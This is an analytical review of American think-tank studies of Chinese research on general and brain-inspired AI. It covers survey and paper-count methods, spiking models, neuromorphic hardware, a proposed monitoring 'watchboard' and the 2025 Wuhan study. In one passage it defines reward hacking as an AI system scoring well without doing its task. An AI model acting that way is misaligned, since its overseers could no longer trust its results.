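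A strength of the wording is its definition of AGI, which avoided the ambiguity of the Chinese term. But the question set no deadline, and "lead to" could mean anything from supplying one useful idea to being sufficient alone. The survey also had no question about whether other kinds of AI would lead to AGI, so a yes could have come from a respondent who thought all AI research was heading there or from one who thought only brain-inspired research was.

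Among respondents who expected AGI, 63% thought it was more than ten years away. Only 35% of all respondents called brain-inspired AI transformational. The rest saw it as a normal step in AI research or as one approach among many.

About 84% of the survey's respondents thought brain-inspired AI would have more impact over the following five years than competing approaches. By the end of that period in early 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, language models had clearly had more impact. This is a reason to give the respondents' predictions about AGI less weight, though it does not show that those predictions are wrong.

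The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that some Chinese researchers take AGI seriously, but it cannot show how common that view is. It is also not evidence of government intentions, because it covers researchers' expectations rather than policy.

Hannas and colleagues called the survey "exploratory" and published the response rate. Hannas and Chang repeated the 74% and 83% figures in their 2021 follow-up article without giving the number of respondents, so readers could not tell that the 83% represented about 20 people. They also wrote that AGI was "possible in some form by the end of the decade", which was earlier than most respondents who predicted AGI had expected it.

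### Counting papers by keyword

The 2020 study also used CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals. It started with about 22,000 documents and narrowed them to much smaller sets, including 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019. The annual number of these papers rose from 8 to 112 over that period. It jumped to 102 in 2016, when the China Brain Project began, then fell to 80 in 2017.

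Hannas and colleagues interpret the rise as an accelerating effort to merge AI and neuroscience. Their co-author Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist, suggests another explanation for part of it, writing that the more provincial institutes were "happy to take the extra funding" and continued the same work. She adds that a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, was genuinely interested. The search terms included "brain-inspired intelligence" and "brain-inspired computing", so a laboratory that merely adopted the fashionable name would have raised the count.

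The authors next sorted the papers by keyword into ten topics, such as planning, attention and recognising objects in a scene. They could place 352 of them and concluded that Chinese researchers were working on every topic that marks a serious programme. The topics came partly from briefings for MICrONS, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. In 2016 MICrONS set out to reverse-engineer a cubic millimetre of the cerebral cortex to improve machine learning. The comparison therefore shows that Chinese scientists study many of the same questions as scientists funded by American intelligence agencies.

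Other parallels include IBM's work on brain simulation, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported under a programme called SyNAPSE, and Europe's Human Brain Project. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese effort "is not unique", but they think China has advantages in its national commitment, its looser rules on experiments and data, and its supply of laboratory monkeys. These advantages may well help China to do the research faster, but they do not make it a sign of an AGI programme unless the American and European projects were signs of one too.

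### How 850 papers were chosen

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, which Hannas, Chang and two colleagues at CSET published in July 2023, is a more ambitious attempt. They used Chinese- and English-language papers from 2018 to 2022 to test whether China's claims to be working toward AGI were "genuine". They drew up 12 topics based on problems that AI had not yet solved. Some were close to human psychology, such as emotion, self-awareness, memory and "sensemaking", which includes reasoning and common sense. Others were broad areas of AI: perception, pattern recognition, reinforcement learning, generative models and hardware.

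They built the collection in four steps:

1. Keyword searches in several databases produced about 500 papers. The team removed pure neuroscience and studies that only used AI to analyse brain data, and set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces.
2. They scored the remaining papers. A paper earned two points if their expert considered it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third reached the required three points.
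3. They looked for other work by the authors of those high-scoring papers and found about 130 more. After removals, the total was 506.
4. They searched again by NSFC funding code, conference, institute website and the names of scientists from earlier CSET studies. After more pruning they had 850 papers.

Removing pure neuroscience improved on the 2020 list of institutes and would probably have excluded the mouse study, but other steps favoured the conclusion. Papers earned a point for national funding, so the collection leans toward state-funded work and cannot serve as independent evidence of how much the state supports this research. A paper could also pass without the expert's approval if, for example, it had NSFC funding, appeared in a good journal and had many citations.

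The names of scientists cause a similar problem, because the CSET team found some of the papers by searching for people and institutes it already knew. It reports that 17 of 20 organisations it had identified in 2022 as focused on AGI appeared in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions overall. The team treats this as confirmation of its earlier list, but the searches may account for part of the result.

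Peking University had the most papers, with 153, followed by CASIA with 152, Tsinghua with 139, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 104 and Zhejiang University with 61. BIGAI, which existed for only about two years of the period, had 39. The team says that BIGAI and the top four institutions, all in Beijing, account for 587 papers, or 70% of the collection.

That percentage is too high because the 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, which counts a paper twice if its authors come from two of them. Joint papers must be common, because CASIA's director is also dean of the Academy university's AI school and BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua. Beijing would still lead after correcting for the double counting.

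The study also describes a "broad talent base" of more than 2,000 people. It recorded 1,760 names, only 245 of which appeared on more than one paper. Ten people had seven or more papers, including CASIA's Xu Bo and Zeng Yi. Another of the ten, Wang Feiyue, held posts at both CASIA and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The figures suggest that a small group had a sustained interest and a much larger group published once on a related topic.

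### From papers to state policy

The 2023 study concludes that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". It gives three reasons: the State Council named general AI in its 2017 plan, leading scientists say they are pursuing it, and Chinese researchers have published on the obstacles to building it.

The third step is well supported, but any country with thousands of AI researchers will produce papers on perception, reasoning and learning from few examples. A better test would be to run the same searches for the United States, Britain or South Korea and compare the results. If the American collection were larger, as seems likely, few people would infer a federal policy to build AGI. The study suggests that comparing China's efforts with those of other countries would be useful, but this was not one of its goals.

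The collection also cannot show what share of Chinese AI research such papers make up. The team left out thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other applications, and says the 850 do not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. For scale, it cites a Stanford estimate that Chinese and American researchers co-wrote 9,660 AI papers in 2021. The team counted 61 papers that discuss AGI in general without working on a particular problem.

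The topics also do not show why a paper was written. A laboratory may study artificial emotion to build a better call-centre assistant, or because the NSFC had a funding category for it. The study partly concedes this when it describes the research as leading to AGI "by design or default". Only design would be evidence of a policy, and finding it would require reading grant applications and programme guides. The study also acknowledges that its choice of papers depended on expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce, although the spreadsheet and the papers are open to inspection.

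The study shows that senior people at well-funded state institutes in China were publishing serious work on general AI before ChatGPT was released, which refutes the claim that Chinese talk of general AI is empty.

### The argument that China backs several routes

CSET's emphasis changed after ChatGPT's release. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025), Hannas and colleagues argue that American companies have invested almost entirely in language models, while China also invests in brain-inspired and embodied AI. They warn that if language models stall, the United States may have no alternative, and China could come to dominate general AI as it did solar panels.

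The studies' evidence begins with Chinese scientists' criticisms of language models. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua thinks the models use computing power inefficiently and do not "truly understand the physical world". Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says they reason poorly and do not detect their own errors. Zeng Yi believes researchers must mirror the brain's structure and mechanisms to build AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". But several of the critics build language models themselves. Tang Jie of Tsinghua founded the model developer Zhipu and expects models to keep improving as they grow, although he doubts size alone will be enough.

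Official support exists but is less specific. In 2023 the Beijing city government promised to explore "new paths", but listed this after four items on large models. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China should explore the development of general AI "in multiple ways". Neither statement includes the amount of money each route receives.

The paper search is the weakest part of the study. The authors found 78 papers that mentioned both general AI and language models, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the rest. Judging by their titles, only three of the 24 propose a brain-inspired method. Several others are about improving language models through prompting or fine-tuning, and any active research community publishes work on the faults of its tools. Another discusses what ChatGPT could do for economics.

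The claim that American research is a "monoculture" is more accurate for the big companies than for the country as a whole. Asia Business Outlook reports that Intel, for instance, announced Hala Point, a brain-inspired computer with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, in 2024.

Later evidence weighs against the paper's technical premise that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine" and that methods such as having a model write out its steps did not solve the problem. In November 2026 a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* and said that a proof-checking program had certified it. Such models may still lack something, but they can reason at the level of leading researchers in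 at least some fields.

Zhang's criticism about the physical world and Zheng's about reliability hold up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, and 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception. Whether language models will need additions to reach AGI therefore remains open, but the claim that they are a dead end looks much less likely than it did in January 2025.

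### How a spiking network works

The value of China's second route depends on what brain-inspired systems can do. Most of the Chinese systems use spiking neural networks. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and passes on the result every time the network runs, even if the result is close to zero.

A spiking neuron has a memory and is usually silent. It keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, which grows with each input and slowly leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its neighbours and the total drops. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a standard version of the rule:

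*v*(*t*+1) = *λv*(*t*) − *V·s*(*t*) + *x*(*t*+1)

Here *v* is the total, *λ* is the fraction that remains after leakage, *x* is the new input, *V* is the threshold, and *s* is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the neuron keeps 90% of its total at each step, and every input is 0.6. After the first step the total is 0.6, so the neuron doesn't fire. After the second it is 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, so the neuron fires. The total then drops, and the neuron fires again on the fourth step. A stronger input would make it fire more often.

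Spiking networks appeal to researchers because they can save energy. A neuron that receives no spikes has nothing to compute, and because a spike is a 1, the hardware can add weights without multiplying. But these savings require special "neuromorphic" chips. GPUs are built for dense multiplication, and large spiking networks are hard to train on them because of the neurons' on-off signals and constantly changing totals.

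### SpikingBrain

CASIA's SpikingBrain models are the most direct attempt to combine the two routes. The first pair, from September 2025, had 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues made them by converting an existing language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using about 2% of the data that training a comparable model normally takes. They used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, which was an achievement because most large models depend on Nvidia's.

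The result that attracted most attention was the smaller model's speed on long inputs. Given 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), it began its answer more than 100 times faster than an ordinary model. An ordinary language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. SpikingBrain instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and compares each token only with the most recent text. The speedup comes from this change and owes little to the spikes. Pan and colleagues compare the summary to human memory, but developers of ordinary language models use the same technique.

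The team also simplified the neurons to make training practical. It removed the leakage and turned each neuron's output into a whole number in a single step. The model computes with these numbers on a GPU, and they become a series of spikes only on neuromorphic hardware. In the 2020 CSET study's terms, SpikingBrain is closer to weak than to strong brain-inspired AI.

The second version followed in April 2026. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted the small model Qwen3-4B using fewer than 7,000 GPU hours and kept more than 95% of its performance on general tests on average. Given 4 million tokens, the converted model began answering about ten times faster than the original. From a simulation, they estimate that a neuromorphic chip design using spikes would need 46% to 48% less power than one using ordinary 8-bit numbers. Popular AI (2026), in *SpikingBrain explained*,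 notes that the largest speed tests still ran on data-centre GPUs.

SpikingBrain processes very long texts with less computation, but with a small loss of ability. It could not have been built without its parent models, and it has not shown any skill that they lacked.

The team's funding is better evidence of a state link. According to Zhao Guangli (2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, the team won support in 2024 from a scheme that the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs with the Ministry of Finance, for a project whose title refers to a "brain-inspired general-intelligence large model". This is an example of the state funding for alternative routes to general intelligence that Hannas and colleagues described. But Zhao describes the work as "non-mainstream", and a student recalls that some members of the team worried it would delay their degrees. If China's government is funding several routes to general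 intelligence, this project seems to be a fairly small part of that effort.

### The Darwin machines and other chips

Zhejiang University has concentrated on hardware. In August 2025 it presented Darwin Monkey, which the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes as the first brain-inspired computer with 2 billion neurons to use dedicated neuromorphic chips. It has 960 Darwin 3 chips and more than 100 billion connections, and uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). *Darwin3* (2023), the paper on the chip, acknowledges government grants from the national key research programme, the NSFC and Zhejiang province.

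Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that the developers hope the machine will help neuroscientists simulate brains and be a step toward AGI. Its use in neuroscience is much nearer than AGI. The machine's two billion neurons are close to the number in a macaque's cerebral cortex but only about a third of the number in the animal's whole brain, and the number of neurons does not measure intelligence. The machine also has only about 50 connections per neuron, whereas a human neuron can have up to 50,000.

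*DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a related system that simulated a zebrafish brain with 70,000 neurons and a mouse brain with about 9.5 million. It reports a high correlation for the wiring of the zebrafish brain but only 0.645 for the mouse, where 1 would be a perfect match. It concludes that the system can reproduce the "broad structural patterns" of more complex brains, which is useful for neuroscience but far from reproducing what a mouse can do.

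Some "brain" chips have even less to do with general AI. In July 2026 a team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described one in *Science*. Chik (2026) covered it for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*. Jin Haotian (2026) explains in *首款神经动力学芯片问世* that the chip performs calculations inside its memory, which saves the time of moving data back and forth. The speedup in Chik's headline was for reconstructing the folded surface of the cerebral cortex, and the team hopes the chip will be used in brain surgery and early screening for Alzheimer's disease. CSET's 2023 search would probably have picked up a paper like this, because the search's hardware topic included processing in memory.

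### What the field's leaders now promise

Zhang Xu, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the 20 leading figures in the 2020 CSET study, has promoted the field for more than a decade. In 2016 he and his co-authors expected "major breakthroughs" in brain-like computers and brain-inspired AI by 2025. In a September 2026 interview presented in *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (冀, 2026), Zhang says that the field is short of trained people and that industry has not yet widely adopted the technology. According to the article, total investment in Chinese brain-inspired AI is just over 3 billion yuan, or about $430 million.

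Zhang still calls brain-inspired AI a new system of theory and technology for the future. He emphasises lower energy use, lower cost and privacy. Privacy would improve because a hospital or household could train a model on its own data without sending it elsewhere. He hopes that devices that can do this will reach ordinary homes within five years.

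## The 2022 attempt to build a monitoring system

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, published in July 2022, Hannas and colleagues tried to build a "watchboard" that would alert American analysts whenever a Chinese body took a visible step toward general AI. They used "general AI" to mean broadly capable AI that need not resemble a human mind. The watchboard was meant to run continuously, whereas a survey or a paper count describes a field at one moment. Analysts already had lists of warning signs for weapons of mass destruction, but nobody had compiled one for general AI, partly because researchers do not agree on what it is.

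The authors undertook the project partly to prevent an overreaction. They warned that "fair-minded patriots" might take Chinese proclamations at face value, absorb hype from badly informed pundits and support a crash programme, which would lead to a "dangerous and unnecessary" arms race. They cited as a precedent the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. They added that something similar had nearly happened with AI at least once, but their only source is a private communication from Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, which readers cannot check.

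This is a good argument for monitoring, but a watchboard meant to guard against hype must also be able to report that little is happening. The paper does not always follow its own warning against hype. Its recommendations say that China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 "cannot be dismissed as rhetoric", and that the survival of liberal democracy depends on the ability to monitor Chinese technology.

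### From a seed list to an alert

The method had seven steps:

1. The authors drew up a seed list of 30 organisations, with ten each for mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. CASIA is on two of the lists, so there are 29 different bodies.
2. They added people: Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors whom they found through keyword searches of Chinese journals.
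3. They entered all this in spreadsheets designed to feed a relational database, which stores people and organisations in linked tables. An analyst could then ask which scientists at one institute had published with another.
4. They merged different names for the same person or body.
5. They compiled lists of warning signs and a bilingual keyword list, which they meant to keep between 100 and 200 terms.
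6. They planned to run the keywords at regular intervals through their own database, CSET's merged corpus of scholarly literature, and the internet, including Google News and LexisNexis feeds. The corpus then included the Chinese journal database CNKI.
7. Software would flag the matches, and a human reader would decide which ones mattered.

The seed list came from about a dozen types of source that most researchers who read Chinese can use. Another half dozen types needed more resources. The paper did not include either list of source types, but offered to share them "with the usual caveats". It called full automation a "fantasy" of people who had never struggled with messy data in a foreign language.

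Combining different names for the same institution is hard. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai shares a website and a director with the Academy's brain science centre, and the two seem to have merged. The institute is also called the Shanghai Institute of Neuroscience, a shortened form of a much longer former title. Treating these as separate bodies in a database will divide one institute's papers among them, while combining names too readily will credit one body with another's work.

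Personal names cause more trouble. A name in Chinese characters usually identifies someone fairly well, but English-language journals print it in the Roman alphabet without tones and often reduce the given name to initials. Zhu Songchun can become "Zhu, S." For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the 2023 follow-up, the team could not find the characters for 30% of first authors on English-language papers, even though it included Hannas, who has written a book on Asian writing systems. A co-author network built from these papers will combine some different people into one entry and list some individuals twice.

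### Warning signs with other explanations

The appendix has two lists of indicators, one of general events and one of research topics. Many of the general events have ordinary causes:

| Indicator in the appendix | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| "expansion of physical plant" | A university moves to a larger campus |
| "uptick in non-human primate production and research" | Drug companies need more monkeys for testing |
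| "spikes in articles defining 'intelligence'" | A new chatbot makes the subject fashionable |
| "'disappearance' of significant researchers or lines of research" | People retire, change jobs or lose a grant |
| "AI safety research (or announcements)" | Researchers are worried about safety |

An indicator is useful only if it appears more often when a country is approaching general AI than when it is not. The indicator "increased budgets" would have applied to almost every country with an AI industry. The 2022 paper did not assign weights or thresholds, though it proposed regular surveys of AI experts to set the weights later. It also acknowledged that progress toward advanced AI can hardly be evaluated objectively.

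The safety indicator has another problem. The list also includes "reward hacking", which normally means that an AI system earns a high score without doing its task. Here the term has a different meaning. According to a note, China takes part in safety projects to build trust and encourage monitors "to look the other way". On that reading, Chinese work on AI safety is a reason for suspicion, but its absence would not be reassuring either.

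Several of the Chinese keywords are mistranslations. For "architecture search", a method of designing neural networks automatically, the list has 建筑搜索, which refers to the architecture of buildings. For "embodiment" it has 体现, an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show", instead of the AI term 具身. The abbreviation RSI, which in AI stands for recursive self-improvement, appears as "relative strength index", a stock-trading measure. Searches for the first and third terms would mostly find nothing useful, while the second would match papers in every subject. The authors called the lists a first attempt, and their early searches of Chinese journals used only terms they were confident about. The errors may therefore have done no harm in 2022, but they would have mattered in an automatic system.

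### How the choice of keywords changes a count

Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that the search finds. The number of papers an analyst reports depends on both:

reported count = relevant papers × recall ÷ precision

In an invented example, an institute publishes 1,000 papers in a year, 50 of which are really about AGI. One analyst searches only for 通用人工智能, while another adds broad terms from the appendix, such as "common sense", "imagination" and "parameter".

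| Search | Recall | Precision | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers found | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 80% | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Broad | 90% | 15% | 45 | 255 | 300 |

The first analyst reports half the true number and the second reports six times as many as there are. Counts can also show a false trend. Suppose the institute does the same research the next year, but 通用人工智能 has become a fashionable phrase and twice as many of the relevant papers use it. The narrow search now has a recall of 80%, so if its precision is unchanged, the reported count doubles from 25 to 50. The same error could affect any count that spans April 2023, when the Politburo adopted the phrase.

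Hannas and colleagues did not estimate precision or recall for their keywords. CSET has done so for a later program that identifies papers on AI safety. *Merged Academic Corpus*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's guide to CSET's literature data, gives the program's precision as 73.1% and its recall as 79.8%. If there were 1,000 relevant papers, the program would miss about 200 of them and include about 290 irrelevant ones. Its total of about 1,090 would be nearly right, but the irrelevant papers would matter to anyone who used the list to name authors or institutes. Even two human readers who classified the same 256 papers agreed on only 75% of them.

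### Xiamen University

The authors described two early tests of their approach, one a success and one a failure. The success was Xiamen University, on the south-east coast, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had led an "artificial brain" project until about 2011. Seth Baum, who surveys AGI projects around the world, dropped it from his inventory in 2017. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched their database and the internet to see whether the work had resumed. They found a revived AI institute with an unusually high number of tenured or tenure-track posts, and listed eight further signs that the university intended to work toward AGI:

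- The AI institute studies machine vision, pattern recognition and cognitive science, and has teams working on hybrid intelligence and on AI that combines several media.
- It has research partnerships with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.
- Ji Rongrong, a professor there, complained that AI systems forget old skills when they learn new ones, a problem whose solution the authors describe as the "key to AGI".
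- The institute and Tencent announced that "multi-modal fusion", which combines data such as images and text, would lead to AGI.
- Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, is a visiting professor at a provincial laboratory in the university.
- Xiamen researchers published a prominent paper on fluid-based devices that process signals in a brain-like way.
- The dean of humanities and two colleagues supplied slides on the definition of AGI for a Chinese conference in 2020.
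- Jiang Min, a professor of informatics, writes papers with Goertzel and works on AGI.

These signs show that several people at Xiamen were interested in AGI, and Jiang's work is the most direct evidence. The other signs are weaker. Many universities study machine vision or work with large technology companies. Two of the eight signs concern Goertzel. A single document is the cited source for the tenured posts, the research fields and the company partnerships. None of the signs is a budget, a project plan or an instruction from the state.

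The authors then counted papers that Xiamen researchers had written with organisations that had AGI programmes or, in their view, would have them:

| Organisation | Joint papers |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 93 |
| Huawei | 46 |
| Baidu | 24 |
| CASIA | 16 |
| Alibaba | 11 |

Hannas and colleagues do not say they restricted these papers by topic. Tencent makes games and a messaging app, and Huawei makes phones, so a joint paper might be about compressing video or sharpening photographs. The table also lacks a comparison. If a similar university with no history of AGI research had written 90 papers with Tencent, Xiamen's 93 would mean very little. They acknowledge that the papers show "the existence of collaboration networks only". In the terms used for state links, these links count as co-authorship, and only CASIA is a state institute.

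A separate chart counts AGI-themed papers from Xiamen by year. The count never exceeds 16, so a few enthusiastic researchers could account for most of any rise or fall.

The paper concluded that the search had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference" because the university was moving back toward AGI research. The difference is important because any large university may have a few professors interested in AGI, whereas a programme means that someone with a budget has decided to pursue it. The search found interested professors but no programme, a useful negative result that could have calmed the fears the paper had warned about.

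### How the authors overlooked Wuhan

The authors had followed Chinese AI for years but had overlooked how much research came from Wuhan, in central China. In mid-2021 they ranked organisations by the number of AI papers they had published in CNKI journals in 2020. They were surprised to find that Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second in the country, with 1,249 papers, and that two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20.

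They had missed or dismissed other signs, including two unusually large brain-research grants, a series of AGI conferences that a Wuhan professor had organised since 2016, and the opening of a city computing centre in May 2021. That same month, CASIA, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city. The paper called this "impossible to ignore" but admitted that the whole development had gone unnoticed until recently.

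The researchers blamed the lack of a robust monitoring system, but their own account suggests more specific reasons. They expected important work to be in Beijing and Shanghai, and they started their seed list from institutes they already knew. They had also seen the larger grant in time but set it aside as an outlier, so more data would not have helped with that.

Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. The conference organiser, Liu Kai, had left Wuhan for another province in 2017. The School of Information Management had already ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers, so its position in 2020 was not a sudden rise. Sichuan University's computer science college rose from 18th to fifth over the same period, and a watchboard would presumably have flagged that too. Judging such a system would require knowing how many cities it would have flagged and how many of those alerts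 would have been worth reading.

The ranking may also contain a naming error. It lists single schools, such as Wuhan's school of information management, beside whole universities such as Zhejiang and Nanjing. Because 1,249 AI papers in a year would be extraordinary for one such school, the database may have credited it with papers from the rest of Wuhan University. If so, the city would still rank highly, but the surprising part of the finding would disappear. Hannas and colleagues published a full study of Wuhan in 2025.

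### The grants that did not fit the table

The overlooked funding came from the NSFC. In 2020 the authors had compiled a table of its grants for what they considered forerunners of AGI, using incomplete data from a website that lists awards.

| Field | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 31 grants, $2.5 million | 19 grants, $2.0 million |
| Connectomics | 18 grants, $4.0 million | 11 grants, $1.4 million |
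| Brain-computer interfaces | 20 grants, $1.7 million | 19 grants, $2.2 million |
| Total | 69 grants, $8.1 million | 49 grants, $5.6 million |

The average grant was about $118,000 in 2018 and $114,000 in 2019. According to the study, these sums are small by American standards, and local funds usually supplement them.

They left out two grants because of their size. Luo Qingming received $10.2 million for a system to map whole brains, and Li Pengcheng received $2.8 million for high-resolution imaging of the brain's connections. Both men were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

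Leaving out such large awards makes sense for describing a typical grant, but it distorts the totals. Luo's grant alone was larger than the 69 listed grants for 2018 combined. The table shows funding falling by 31% from 2018 to 2019. With Luo's grant included, funding rose by 94% if the grant dates from 2019 and fell by 69% if it dates from 2018. The paper does not give the grant's year, so readers cannot tell from the table whether funding grew or shrank.

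The two grants are together worth $13.0 million, almost as much as the other 118 grants combined, so one university in Wuhan received at least 49% of the identified funding. If both grants count as connectomics, that field's share of the funding rises from 39% to 69%.

This is good evidence that the state paid for brain mapping in Wuhan, but much weaker evidence about AI. The Chinese title of Luo's project says that the system classifies cells by type, which the paper's English translation leaves out. The institute Luo founded hopes to use brain maps to improve brain-inspired AI, but a machine that maps cells would be just as useful to researchers studying Alzheimer's disease.

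### What became of the watchboard

The 2022 study describes a pilot that still needed an owner, stable funding and better software. Hannas and colleagues proposed a team of about eleven people, six of them linguists, and offered to pass on their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation. They thought no existing intelligence agency was suited to run the watchboard. No organisation seems to have accepted the offer, and the watchboard does not appear to have gone into regular operation.

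CSET analysts used the project's indicators and keywords to help select the 850 papers in their 2023 study of cognitive AI. That work relied so heavily on reading and sorting by hand that CSET called the approach "not sustainable" and asked for a national programme to take over. The same analysts have continued to publish individual studies, including one on embodied AI from December 2025 that is listed in CSET's *Peer Watch*. Other CSET researchers have built a dataset of thousands of PLA procurement documents, according to CSET's *Letter from the Director*.

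The closest thing to a working watchboard is Scout, which CSET launched in September 2023. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO Scout*, editors screen articles from 13 sources, including CASIA's research news, the science ministry's newspaper and the website of the defence industry agency SASTIND. A language model drafts English summaries, two editors check them, and subscribers can choose a daily, weekly or monthly email. The observatory's *Introducing Scout* says Scout is meant to help people avoid missed developments, hype and misunderstanding, aims the 2022 project shared. The observatory's blog shows that Scout was still publishing in January 2026.

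Scout is less ambitious than the watchboard. It covers Chinese technology in general, has no indicators of progress toward AGI, and comes with a warning against using it for quantitative analysis. It could well have picked up the announcement of Wuhan's general AI platform, but it would probably have missed the $10.2 million grant, which appeared in a funding database rather than in the news.

### Losing access to Chinese databases

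The literature searches have become harder to repeat. CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) reports that China's internet regulator imposed new oversight on some of this material in March 2023. From 1 April, foreign users lost access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks, census data and, according to the librarians' statement, patents.

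Foreign researchers soon met limits on other services too. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) lists the company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha and the financial data provider Wind among them. Analysts can use company records to find out who owns a laboratory's spin-off firms, so these limits affect more than paper counts.

American monitoring may have contributed to the restrictions. The Wall Street Journal found that the restrictions were partly a response to think tanks' research on military-civil fusion, according to a Fox News report, *China clamps down on access to public data* (McFall, 2023). In a note to their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues had already advised discretion in online searches because of "the potential for data removal".

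The first reports overstated the loss. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* pointed out that CNKI's largest database, which contains its academic journals, stayed open. CNKI later reopened much of the rest. *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored*, a notice from CNKI's American distributor, East View, lists theses, conference proceedings and yearbooks as available again by April 2024. In one subscription package, however, East View still offered only abstracts for dissertations in seven of ten subject series, including one that covers electronics and information science and another that includes military affairs.

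Theses could be especially valuable for this kind of work. In 2023, CSET thought, based on titles, that a higher share of theses than of journal articles might concern general AI. The team could not read the theses in full because Georgetown's library did not subscribe to them, not because of the restrictions.

Access to bulk data is the more lasting problem. A scholar with a library subscription can still search CNKI's journals and read articles one at a time, but the watchboard needed records of millions of papers that software could search. The Emerging Technology Observatory no longer lists CNKI among the sources of CSET's corpus. It says that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to journals covered by earlier versions of the corpus, and it advises particular caution with results about Chinese institutions. CSET could not use the present corpus to rebuild the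 ranking that drew its attention to Wuhan.

The remaining sources favour papers in English, and therefore institutes that publish abroad. Provincial universities that publish mainly in Chinese, which the authors most feared overlooking, will be harder to see. A drop in the number of Chinese papers after 2023 may reflect lost access rather than a change in research. It would be easy to mistake one for the other, because the watchboard's indicators include the "disappearance" of a line of research as a warning sign.

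## The Wuhan study of 2025

In May 2025, nearly three years after admitting that they had overlooked Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues published a full study of the city. They argue that CASIA, Huawei and a group led by Peking University are using Wuhan as a test bed for a different kind of AGI. In their account, institutes supply AI to the city's factories, laboratories and public services. The AI learns from the people and machines it interacts with, and the improved version is then deployed in the city again. The Communist Party's values guide the system, and the authorities plan to extend it to the whole country.

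If the study is right, Wuhan has the concrete AGI programme that China's national plans lack. But the study combines several projects, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### The computing centres and Zidong Taichu

The industrial work came first, starting with the general AI platform of May 2021. CASIA and Huawei's local partner on the platform was the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, a technology district. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, in the same zone, started that month with a capacity of 100 petaflops (one petaflop is 1,000 trillion calculations per second) and had 400 by September 2024.

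The centre hosts Zidong Taichu (紫东太初), a multimodal large model that came out in 2021. Its third version has a claimed 100 billion parameters. CASIA and Huawei developed it with Wuhan AI Research, an institute that CASIA has led since December 2021.

The Wuhan Supercomputing Center, which opened in November 2022, is next door. Hannas and colleagues say it mainly serves fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and national defence. Their source is a provincial government notice from a month before the opening, so it is evidence of intended military use but not of any particular military job.

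Most of the documented customers are ordinary. By September 2024 the AI centre reportedly served 300 companies. One research institute uses the two centres to map gene activity in tissue, and Wuhan University and Huawei have written software that interprets satellite images. A local industry association counted 995 "AI enterprises" in Wuhan in 2023. According to an endnote in the study, these companies use AI but do not necessarily make it.

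### The social simulator

The newer part began in November 2022, when Peking University set up the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the same district. Its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, used to be a professor of electrical engineering in Ohio. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs BIGAI.

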